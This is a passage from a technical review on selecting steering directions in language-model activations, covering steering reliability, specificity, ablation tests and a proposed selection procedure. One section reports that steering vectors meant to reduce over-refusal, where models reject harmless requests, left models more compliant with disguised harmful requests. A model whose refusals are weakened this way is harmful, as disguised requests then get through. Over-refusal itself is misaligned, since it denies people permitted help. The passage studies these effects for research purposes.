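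When nothing corrects the errors, the probe can still help decide which answers to withhold. Liu used a correctness probe to keep the 60% of test answers it rated most likely to be right. Accuracy on those answers was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

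## What should be measured besides held-out accuracy?

Held-out accuracy measures how well a direction classifies activations from the unsteered model. A direction meant for control also needs tests of how the model behaves when the direction is added to its activations. Measurements on the labelled activations alone take much less compute and can rule out poor candidates, but choosing among the rest requires testing the model's behaviour.

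| Criterion | Needs new model runs? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Steering effect at an equal side effect | Yes | Decides |
| Reliability across inputs | Yes | Decides |
| Specificity | Yes | Decides |
| Transfer to other prompts and models | Yes | Decides for each new setting |
| Stability under resampling | No | Screens out noisy vectors |
| Agreement with the mean difference | No | Screens out vectors likely to steer weakly |
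| Necessity | Yes | Matters for suppressing or explaining a behaviour |

### Why a probe can't grade its own steering

Steering a model and then probing it at the same layer doesn't show how later layers respond. Adding a steering vector always raises the score of its own probe at that layer, before the later layers run.

Using a separately trained probe doesn't solve the problem. Adding the whole mean difference Δμ to every activation without the concept makes their average equal to the average with the concept. Every linear probe at that layer then gives the two groups the same average score, whatever the model goes on to write. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) plotted steered activations for one behaviour that was easy to steer and one that was hard. For both behaviours, the steered activations overlapped the genuine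 ones along the directions of a Fisher discriminant and a logistic probe, so the plots did not show which behaviour was harder to steer.

A probe at a later layer is less circular, because the change has passed through part of the model by then. But it still measures detection, and the model's output can be measured instead.

### Steering effect against random and rival directions

The basic test is the average change in the target behaviour on held-out prompts, with each candidate's strength set so that all have equal side effects. The comparison should include random directions, because a general disturbance to the model can also change the behaviour. *Genesis Steering* (2026) scored refusal vectors alongside a random direction, which did far worse than the fitted vectors but did not score zero.

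Comparing a fitted direction with one random direction gives little idea of how well a direction can do by chance. If the fitted direction were no better than random ones, it would still beat all N of them with probability 1/(N + 1). Beating 19 random directions therefore corresponds to a 5% significance level, and beating 99 to 1%. The random directions need to have the same side effect as the fitted one, not just the same length.

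A vector can beat every random direction and still not be specific to its label. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests for this with pairs of vectors that have competing targets. In the OLMo and Qwen models, the two vectors of a pair moved the scores for both targets the same way or left them unchanged. In Llama, they moved both scores the same way on one set of situations and had almost no effect on another. Written instructions shifted all three models selectively toward the requested target, which shows that the scores could register a selective change.

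### How many inputs move the wrong way?

An average effect can hide many failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families and 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about traits and opinions that a model might express. Their steering vector was the mean difference in activations at the answer token. They added it with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and each time recorded the logit of the target answer minus that of the other answer. Their steerability score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these seven values.

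They calculated the slope for individual questions as well as for whole datasets. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering pushed the model away from the target answer. The answer format was part of the cause. Although the training data contained each format equally often, the models were easier to steer when the target answer was a particular letter, or "Yes" rather than "No". The letter that was easier to steer toward differed between datasets, so balancing the data did not remove the bias. Reporting results separately for each format would at least reveal it.

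A slope can also hide a reversal. Suppose the seven multipliers change the logit difference by −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0 and −0.5. The slope is 0.75, which looks like successful steering, but the effect peaks at a multiplier of 0.5 and has the wrong sign at 1.5. The whole curve is therefore worth plotting, including strengths beyond the one intended for use.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether better training prompts would help. They built seven kinds of prompt by combining a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each of 36 datasets, they estimated vectors from 250 examples in the same Llama 2 model and tested them on 500 others.

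All seven kinds of prompt raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, depending on the prompt type, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by 8 to 23. Even there, roughly 10% to 22% of questions moved the wrong way.

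The average effect can be highly statistically significant even when many of the individual effects are negative. If the effects follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, the mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero, which is nearly ten standard errors with 500 questions.

Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the prompts used, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were mostly easy to steer with the others. Braun found much weaker agreement on individual questions, and it was negative for some pairs of prompt types. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore fail on different inputs.

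### Predicting reliability from the training pairs

In both studies, Braun looks for the cause of unreliability in the training activations. Each pair of texts gives one activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement among the differences is their average cosine similarity to the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved in the wrong direction.

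Braun also divided the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio, R, is at least 1, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is exactly 1/R. The lengths varied fairly little, so the average cosine was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below about 0.25 for the least steerable. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair differs along a direction about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

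The other predictor is how well the classes separate along Δμ. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. Effects were also larger and failures fewer when d′ was higher, possibly because a fixed shift moves most activations into the other group only when the groups are compact. This pattern did not hold across models in Sadeghi and Becker's results, where Gemma's mean difference barely detected truthfulness but still steered better than LLaMA's.

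Braun also measured separation (d′) along the Fisher and logistic directions. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the classes separated completely along Fisher's direction and overlapped only slightly along the logistic one. This separation is weak evidence, because Braun measured d′ on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions even randomly labelled activations would separate. d′ along Fisher's direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along Δμ.

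These predictors are useful for comparing concepts, but much less useful for choosing λ for one concept. The direction with the highest average cosine to the pair differences is always close to Δμ if the differences have similar lengths. The direction with the highest d′ on new data is the best classifier, or close to it. Choosing λ by either measure would therefore decide in advance whether to favor Δμ or the best classifier. Low agreement can still indicate that a contrast set is unlikely to produce a reliable vector at any λ.

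The evidence comes from one layer of one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. It is also correlational, as Braun notes, so good agreement and good steering might both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

### Damage to related behaviour

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity means that it still preserves them when the inputs change. Each is measured as the score with steering minus the score without it, on the same test.

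One study tested steering against over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such steering should preserve the refusal of requests that really are harmful. The study compared five methods, including the mean difference and a probe's weight vector, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most methods reduced over-refusal, and they largely preserved general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests. But all of them made the models more vulnerable to prompts that disguise a harmful request, even when the training data included harmful requests that the model should refuse.

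Their explanation is that disguised requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests will also increase compliance with disguised ones. Neither the probe nor the mean difference was consistently safer. Divergence on neutral sentences, the side effect that Sadeghi and Becker held equal, measures only general specificity and could easily miss this kind of damage.

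The number of test questions also matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses eleven side-effect metrics, including ones for knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and mathematics. For a given concept, every method gets the same questions, so no method can get an easier set by chance. Several of the benchmarks use 20 questions for each of 500 concepts. The standard error from 20 questions can be as high as 11 percentage points, but over all 500 concepts it falls to about half a point. That is precise enough to compare methods, but judging a single vector would take far more than 20 questions.

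Measuring the steering effect separately from the damage also helps, because a single combined score can improve when steering gets stronger, even if the damage grows too. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) measures the two on separate datasets and reports separate scores.

### Other prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues estimated vectors under one prompt and applied them under another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They divided each vector's steerability under the new prompt by the steerability of a vector estimated under that prompt. This relative steerability is 1 if the old vector works as well as the new one, so a vector doesn't score lower just because every vector steers poorly in that setting.

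Datasets whose vectors steered well under the original prompt mostly did so under changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but steerability was lower on average under the changed prompts. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

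The method transfers to a different model, but an engineer has to estimate the vector again. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer across up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It used 11 simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating.

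A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with worked examples, and it is added to the model's activation. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt, and it replaces the model's own. Both are meant to make the model do the task without examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

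| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. That layer varied widely between models and tasks, and no architectural difference explained which models responded. The study also tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers and uses no concept direction. DoLa clearly improved truthfulness in the first-generation Llama model, which comes from the family on which DoLa's inventors had reported results, but it barely improved truthfulness in most other models.

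None of these methods is a regularized concept direction, so their failure rates don't apply here, but the effect of tuning probably does. Adjusting the number of heads and the strength for each case raised the share at 90% from 20% to 52%, so settings that worked in the original experiments were often wrong elsewhere. Tan and colleagues' high correlation doesn't contradict this, because the same concepts can be easier in two models that need different settings.

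### Stability is a low bar

Resampling tests like RAPTOR's overstate stability when the reduced datasets share most of their examples. Splitting the data into two halves avoids this overlap. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for derailed responses from each half of its items, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

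If the directions fitted on two halves of the data have cosine c, and their errors are like those of a mean difference, directions from two full-sized samples would have a cosine of about 2c/(1 + c). That is 0.90 here, so the full-sample direction would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the direction unlimited data would give. Splitting by topic or source is a stricter test.

Agreement among the training pairs largely determines how fast a mean difference stabilizes. With n pairs of equal length, its cosine with the true mean difference is about

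1/√(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

where R is Braun's ratio of lengths. With 10 pairs, this gives 0.88 for R = 2 and 0.63 for R = 4. Braun found the same pattern, with faster convergence for the more steerable datasets. But with 250 pairs, the values are 0.99 and 0.97. The average has settled in both cases, although the pairs behind it disagree much more when R = 4, and steering is far less reliable. An unstable vector needs more data or more regularization, while a stable one has only passed the easiest test.

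### The mean difference as the safe choice

The cosine between a candidate and Δμ takes almost no time to compute. The two vectors should be estimated from separate halves of the data, because vectors estimated from the same examples share some errors. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, this cosine and the side effect together predicted the truthfulness curves of LLaMA and Qwen fairly well, but not Gemma's.

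Δμ also has theoretical support. Nora Belrose, in a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, proved that it is the best direction to add in the worst case. The proof assumes that the model computes the concept as an unknown linear function of the activation, r·h + b, and that this function predicts the labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. The result holds even if the labels are noisy or the model's concept differs from the one the researcher had in mind.

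The key step is to show that r·Δμ must be positive. If it were not, examples with the concept would have an average score no higher than those without it. The usual classification losses are convex, so replacing each example's score with its class average would not increase the loss. Because the two averages would be equal or in the wrong order, replacing both with a single suitable score would not increase it either. The function would then be no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

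Adding Δμ therefore always moves the model's reading the right way. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. For example, if Δμ is (1, 0), a candidate direction of (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with it. But if r is proportional to (1, 2), adding Δμ raises the reading by 1 unit, while adding the candidate lowers it by 0.4.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, which could be tiny. It assumes that Δμ is known exactly and that the later layers are linear, and it compares pushes of equal length rather than equal side effect. An intermediate direction can easily be better in a typical case, as it was for sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's original experiment. The assumption about the labels can also fail. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, adding the mean difference for invented entities made the model refuse less. If refusal in that experiment depended on a single linear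 reading, that reading can't have predicted the labels better than a constant.

The result applies to every linear reading that predicts the labels, including readings of properties that only correlate with the concept. If positive reviews are longer, and the model has a linear reading of length that predicts the labels, adding Δμ will raise that reading too. Robustness to an unknown r therefore reduces specificity, and a high cosine with Δμ is not desirable when Δμ is confounded.

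One way to look for a confound is to remove the direction of largest within-class variance from the activations, estimate Δμ again and measure the angle between the two estimates. A large angle means that a single high-variance direction dominated the original vector. Only matched texts or a steering test can establish whether that direction belongs to the concept.

The logit lens, which uses the model's output weights, is another screen that takes little compute. Billa compared steering results with how well the lens and a small nonlinear probe decoded each concept. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the probe scored above 0.7 for all five families of factual concepts, but the lens scored zero and mean-difference steering had no effect. The lens suits vectors that promote particular words, but it would wrongly reject some of Nadaf's function vectors.

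### Does removing the direction remove the behaviour?

Successful steering shows that moving activations along w can cause a behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on w to produce it. The usual test is to replace each activation h with h − (w·h)w, which removes the component along w, and see whether the behaviour stops. This test matters most when the goal is to suppress a behaviour, and less when a vector only has to induce one.

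In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the fitted direction reduced derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each half but had little effect on derailment, leaving 19 and 23 derailed responses.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction does not test whether the model depends on a concept. If two coordinates both contain the concept, removing one leaves a copy in the other, and the behaviour can continue even though the model depends on the concept. Removing a direction can also damage the model without erasing the information. On a task with nested brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a newly fitted probe could read the target as well as before.

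Removing a probe's direction is especially likely to leave the concept in place if the probe was tuned for accuracy. If Δμ is the difference between the class averages, removing w from the activations leaves a difference of length ‖Δμ‖·√(1 − cos²(w, Δμ)). The directions at λ = τ, which were among Sadeghi and Becker's best probes, had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so removing one would leave 89% to 97% of the original difference. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports a consistent result at the last layer, where removing the most discriminative direction tested was the least effective.

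Removing Δμ itself makes the class averages equal. By the argument about r·Δμ, no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. According to the EleutherAI post, neutralizing this direction is necessary and sufficient for erasing everything a linear classifier could detect about a two-class concept. The erasure is exact only on the data used to estimate Δμ. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect the concept, and later layers may rebuild the information from other tokens.

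A removal test therefore needs a new probe, fitted after the removal. If the new probe can still read the concept, the behaviour continuing is little evidence about whether it depends on the concept. If the behaviour stops, removing any direction of similar importance might have stopped it too. *Refit the Probe* checks this by removing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Across 32 test conditions, these removals never lowered task accuracy by more than 0.4% of its original value.

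## How should the regularization strength be chosen when the measures disagree?

Brain researchers who interpret classifier weights as maps faced this problem before anyone steered a language model. They want the classifier to predict well and the map to look similar if they repeat the study, but the best regularization strength for one goal may not be the best for the other. Their solutions are only partly useful for steering, because none of them measures the effect of changing the activity that the classifier reads.

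### Accuracy and stability together

*Sparsity Is Better with Stability* (Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda, 2017) compared six penalties on brain scans of 16 students looking at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Each student contributed 84 scans of about 122,000 voxels. Some of the penalties set many weights to zero, and some favour similar weights in neighbouring voxels. An outer loop left out one student at a time for testing. An inner loop left out each of the other 15 in turn to choose the penalty strength, so the test student never influenced the choice.

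One study compared choosing the regularization strength by accuracy alone with choosing it by both accuracy and stability. For the joint choice, it plotted each strength as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the average correlation between the weight maps on the other, and took the point closest to (1, 1). It ruled out choosing by stability alone because a map that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

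| Penalty | Accuracy: chosen by accuracy / jointly | Correlation between maps: chosen by accuracy / jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 86.3% / 83.8% | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| Elastic net | 88.0% / 87.8% | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Total variation | 85.8% / 83.5% | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Sparse total variation | 85.9% / 83.9% | 0.52 / 0.86 |
| Laplacian | 83.7% / 85.0% | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Sparse Laplacian | 87.1% / 86.2% | 0.73 / 0.93 |

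The joint choice made the maps more alike for every penalty and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Similarity increased most where the maps had been least stable.

A second joint criterion replaced the correlation with the overlap between the selected voxels, corrected for chance. Under this criterion, four penalties selected the same main brain regions, but accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points. Baldassarre and colleagues report that the losses were not statistically significant. However, the test could easily have missed a real loss, since there were only 16 students and their accuracies varied a lot, and accuracy fell with all four penalties. The choice of regularization strength was also noisy. For the lasso, selecting for overlap gave a corrected overlap of 59%, while selecting for correlation gave 66%.

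Overlap isn't useful for w_λ, because almost all its entries are nonzero. The correlation criterion applies more directly, since it is nearly the same as the cosine between directions.

### Looking only at stronger penalties

Lim and Yu (2013), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, start from the λ chosen by cross-validation and search only stronger penalties for a more stable solution. They developed the rule for the lasso, which sets many weights to zero.

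They divide the data into ten parts and, for each λ, fit ten models, each with one part left out. Every model then predicts the outcome for all the examples. If ŷ_k is the list of predictions from model k, and ȳ is the average of the ten lists, the instability at that λ is

ES(λ) = (average of ‖ŷ_k − ȳ‖²) / ‖ȳ‖²

The division is necessary because a heavy penalty shrinks all predictions toward zero, where they agree trivially. The rule considers only values of λ at least as large as cross-validation's choice. It picks the one at a local minimum of ES, or at the lowest such minimum if there are several. If there are none, it picks the λ with the lowest ES in that range.

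Cross-validation protects against false minima in ES. When the outcome is unrelated to the predictors, ES can still dip at some penalty by chance. But cross-validation will then probably choose a penalty so heavy that the model contains no predictors, and the new rule must also select an empty model.

Lim and Yu predicted how voxels in the visual cortex responded to 1,500 photographs, using about 10,000 image features. For the 100 most predictable voxels, cross-validation selected 70 features on average and the new rule selected 30. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was almost the same, at 0.735 with cross-validation and 0.730 with the new rule. Each voxel should respond to one area of the image, but the features that only cross-validation selected were scattered across the image, so most of them were probably noise.

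The rule sometimes reduces accuracy. In a simulation with uncorrelated predictors, it raised the prediction error from 0.93 to 1.03. With a correlation of 0.5 between predictors, the two rules gave about the same prediction error.

For steering, the measure of instability should compare the directions themselves. Lim and Yu compare predictions because correlated features can replace one another without affecting the fit, but such replacements matter for a steering vector. The chosen penalty also need not be at a local minimum of instability, because the heaviest penalty here gives the mean difference Δμ, which is a serious candidate, rather than the empty model that the lasso gives.

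The advice to look above the λ that accuracy favours carries over. Sadeghi and Becker almost always found their best steering directions there, but stability alone can't determine how much higher λ should be.

### Closeness to the true map

A direction can be stable and still be wrong, so Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, define interpretability as the average cosine between the true map and the maps estimated from resampled data. They prove that this average is the product of two factors.

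Let w₁, …, w_m be the estimated maps, scaled to length one, let w̄ be their average, and let t be the true map, also of length one. The average cosine with the truth is

w̄·t = ‖w̄‖ · cos(w̄, t)

The first factor, ‖w̄‖, is the average cosine between the estimates and their average direction. Kia and colleagues call it reproducibility. The second, representativeness, is the cosine between that average direction and the true direction. For a concept direction, sampling noise lowers reproducibility and target mismatch lowers representativeness. If reproducibility is 0.95 and representativeness is 0.4, interpretability is only 0.38. More data could raise it to about 0.4 at most if the average direction stayed the same.

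The true map is unknown, so they substitute the mean difference between the brain responses in the two conditions, which Haufe and colleagues showed is the pattern of the best filter. They then choose the penalty with the highest average of interpretability and accuracy, giving a score of zero to any penalty with accuracy below 60%.

In a test on magnetic brain recordings from 16 people who saw faces and scrambled faces, choosing the regularization strength by the joint score instead of accuracy alone lowered accuracy from 83% to 79% but doubled interpretability from 0.31 to 0.62. Reproducibility rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and representativeness from 0.45 to 0.74.

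The gain in representativeness is partly circular, because the score rewards closeness to the mean difference and the test measures that same closeness. A simulation with a known true map gives some independent support. In that simulation, the substitute overstated interpretability, but it rose and fell with the real value and led to the best penalty.

In the recordings, the more interpretable maps came from weaker lasso penalties than the most accurate maps, so searching only stronger penalties would have missed them. The lasso removes features as the penalty grows, which may move the map further from a mean difference spread over many sensors. Increasing regularization is therefore sensible only when the penalty moves the map toward the right target.

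With the 60% floor, the score would usually have rejected the map that Kia and colleagues treat as the best available stand-in for the truth. That map, the mean difference, was only 58% accurate on average as a classifier and fell below the floor in 13 of the 16 people. A similar floor on detection could exclude a good steering vector, such as Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which had an AUROC of only 0.60.

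### What each way of combining criteria assumes

A weighted score requires the user to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another. Choosing the point closest to (1, 1) also sets an exchange rate, though without explicit weights, and the rate changes from point to point. At an accuracy of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.52, this rule trades up to 3.4 points of accuracy for one point of correlation. At the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.93, it trades only up to half a point. Few users would choose these rates deliberately. The three criteria of Gao and colleagues, which include the amount of computation, would require two exchange rates. Steering effects have no natural maximum, so there is no ideal point from which to measure their distance.

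With a constraint, the user sets a minimum for one criterion and maximizes another, for example by choosing the direction with the strongest steering effect among those that meet a minimum stability. This assumes that directions below the minimum are unusable and that extra stability above it has no value. Those assumptions are reasonable for steering, where stability only has to rule out vectors that are mostly noise. Comparing directions at an equal side effect also uses a constraint, on damage instead of stability.

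Someone who can't set a weight or a floor can list the directions that no other direction dominates. One direction dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Removing the dominated directions assumes only that more of each criterion is better, but it usually leaves several candidates and no rule for choosing among them. Adding criteria tends to lengthen the list. If stability is a criterion, the mean difference will often stay on the list however badly it does on the other criteria.

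The one-standard-error rule treats results within one standard error of the best as tied with it, then chooses among them by a preference set in advance. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's runs for truthfulness in LLaMA, the direction at 100τ had the largest steering effect, 0.333. The effect of the mean difference was 0.0003 lower, and the standard error of that gap was 0.0063. Someone who prefers the simpler estimator would therefore use the mean difference.

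Applying the same rule to detection would have selected a weak steering vector. In that run, AUROC peaked at τ and was 0.0065 lower at 10τ. This drop was larger than the standard error of 0.0023, so the rule would have selected τ.

### A selection procedure for steering

The procedure below adds a stability screen to Sadeghi and Becker's design. It is a synthesis and not a tested protocol.

1. Put half of the labelled examples in an estimation set, a quarter in a selection set and a quarter in a confirmation set. Keep all texts about the same question or from the same source together.
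2. On the estimation set, compute the class averages, Σ_W and τ. Then compute the same 14 directions as Sadeghi and Becker, from λ = 0.001τ up to Δμ.
3. Split the estimation set into random halves several times and compute every direction on both halves. Drop any λ for which the average cosine between the halves is below a floor chosen in advance.
4. Use the selection set to measure the steering effect of the remaining directions at an equal side effect, and choose the strongest.
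5. Compare that direction with Δμ on the confirmation set. Keep it if its effect is at least 10% larger and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise use Δμ.

The stability floor can be fairly low because step 4 tests the surviving directions. If the errors behave like those of a mean difference, a cosine of 0.5 between the directions from the two halves of the estimation set implies a cosine of about 0.82 between the direction from the full set and the one unlimited data would give. If every direction fails the screen, the dataset is too small or too noisy, and changing λ won't fix that.

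Step 5 needs new data because the direction chosen in step 4 scored best partly by chance. If 14 directions had the same true effect and independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear about 1.7 standard errors better than it is. Neighbouring values of λ give similar directions with similar errors, so the exaggeration here is smaller.

The 10% margin is a convention that favors the mean difference, Δμ, and it suits cases where Δμ is a sensible default. If the two classes also differ in topic or length, researchers should fix the contrast set before applying the margin. The chosen direction still has to pass the tests for reliability and specificity.

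Measuring 14 directions at six strengths takes 84 steered passes through the test prompts. Sadeghi and Becker's full set of experiments took about 24 hours of job time, with two large GPUs per job. A smaller search over only 10τ, 32τ, 100τ and Δμ would take 24 passes. It would miss an optimum outside that range, but their original experiment had only one such optimum, for truthfulness in LLaMA, and Δμ steered about as well there.

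### Qwen's sentiment directions

Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment in Qwen can illustrate every step except the stability screen, since they estimated each direction only once.

Choosing λ by accuracy alone would have given 3τ, where the AUROC peaked at 0.966. The probe at 3τ steered only about as well as the mean difference, Δμ, and its effect was roughly a third smaller than the peak effect at 32τ. As a multiple of the effect of Δμ, the steering effect was 0.79 at τ, 1.42 at 10τ and 1.51 at 100τ.

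When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment on a coarser grid that omitted 3τ, the AUROCs at τ and 10τ were within one standard error of each other. Detection performance gave almost no reason to prefer either, but the direction at 10τ steered 1.8 times as strongly as the one at τ.

The direction selected on the first 500 held-out reviews had 1.56 times the effect of Δμ on the other 500. This direction passes step 5 easily. The gain was smaller in the matched control, where the directions were estimated from the steering prompts.

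| | Directions from longer reviews | Directions from steering prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| Detection plateau | 3τ | 3τ to 10τ |
| Steering plateau | 32τ | 32τ to 316τ |
| Effect at τ, relative to Δμ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Confirmed gain over Δμ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Effect of Δμ at K = 0.0024 (log-odds) | 0.59 | about 0.46 |
| Effect of the chosen direction at K = 0.0024 | about 0.92 | about 0.60 |

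The last two rows compare the experiments at the same side effect, K, assuming the steering effect grows with √K. The chosen direction passes step 5 with either set of texts, but the one from the longer reviews steers more strongly. An effect of 0.92 multiplies the odds of a positive word by about 2.5, compared with 1.8 for an effect of 0.60.

The relative gain therefore shows whether tuning λ was worthwhile for a given set of texts, and the absolute effect shows which vector to use. By the same calculation, the plain mean difference from the steering prompts in LLaMA would have an effect of about 1.5, compared with about 1.1 for the tuned direction from the longer reviews. Sadeghi and Becker confirmed that tuned direction on new reviews, but this test could not show that other training texts would have given a better vector, so the search should cover the choice of texts as well as λ.

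### One λ for each job

Detection and steering can use different values of λ. Both directions come from the same class averages and covariance, and a second vector adds only a few thousand numbers to store. In the Qwen example, an engineer could use 3τ to detect positive sentiment and 32τ to produce it.

One direction can also be used to detect a concept and another to steer it. For the concept "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to flag questions the model probably couldn't answer, then steered only those questions along Δμ. In LLaMA, steering only the flagged questions cut the number of correct answers replaced with abstentions from 63 to 21 and kept 65% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it cut the number of lost correct answers from 14 to 4 and kept 84% of the added abstentions. It made little difference in Gemma.

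Weaker steering on every question would also have spared correct answers. But when both methods lost the same share of correct answers, the gate produced more abstentions on uncertain errors in all three models. In Qwen, the increase was 25 percentage points with the gate and 12 with weaker steering. In LLaMA, a gate based on the uncertainty of the first answer token worked better than the probe, keeping 90% of the gain while reducing the loss of correct answers to a little under half its original level.

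One shared direction is still useful when the probe score has to determine the size of the push. Suppose u is the probe and v is the steering vector, both of length one. A push of length a along v changes the probe score by a·(u·v). If their cosine is 0.25, a push along v must be four times as long as one along u to reach the same target score, and the side effects may become unacceptable. Researchers also need a single direction to test the claim that a model represents a concept along one line that can be used both to detect the concept and to control it.

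If the same direction has to be used for both detection and steering, accepting slightly lower accuracy can make steering much stronger. For truthfulness in LLaMA, increasing the regularization strength from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to about 0.954 and raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of Δμ's. For sentiment in Qwen, the undominated choices are 3τ, 10τ and 32τ, assuming that the AUROC falls steadily beyond 3τ. Of these, 10τ is a reasonable compromise because it steers nearly as well as the best direction and still detects sentiment well.
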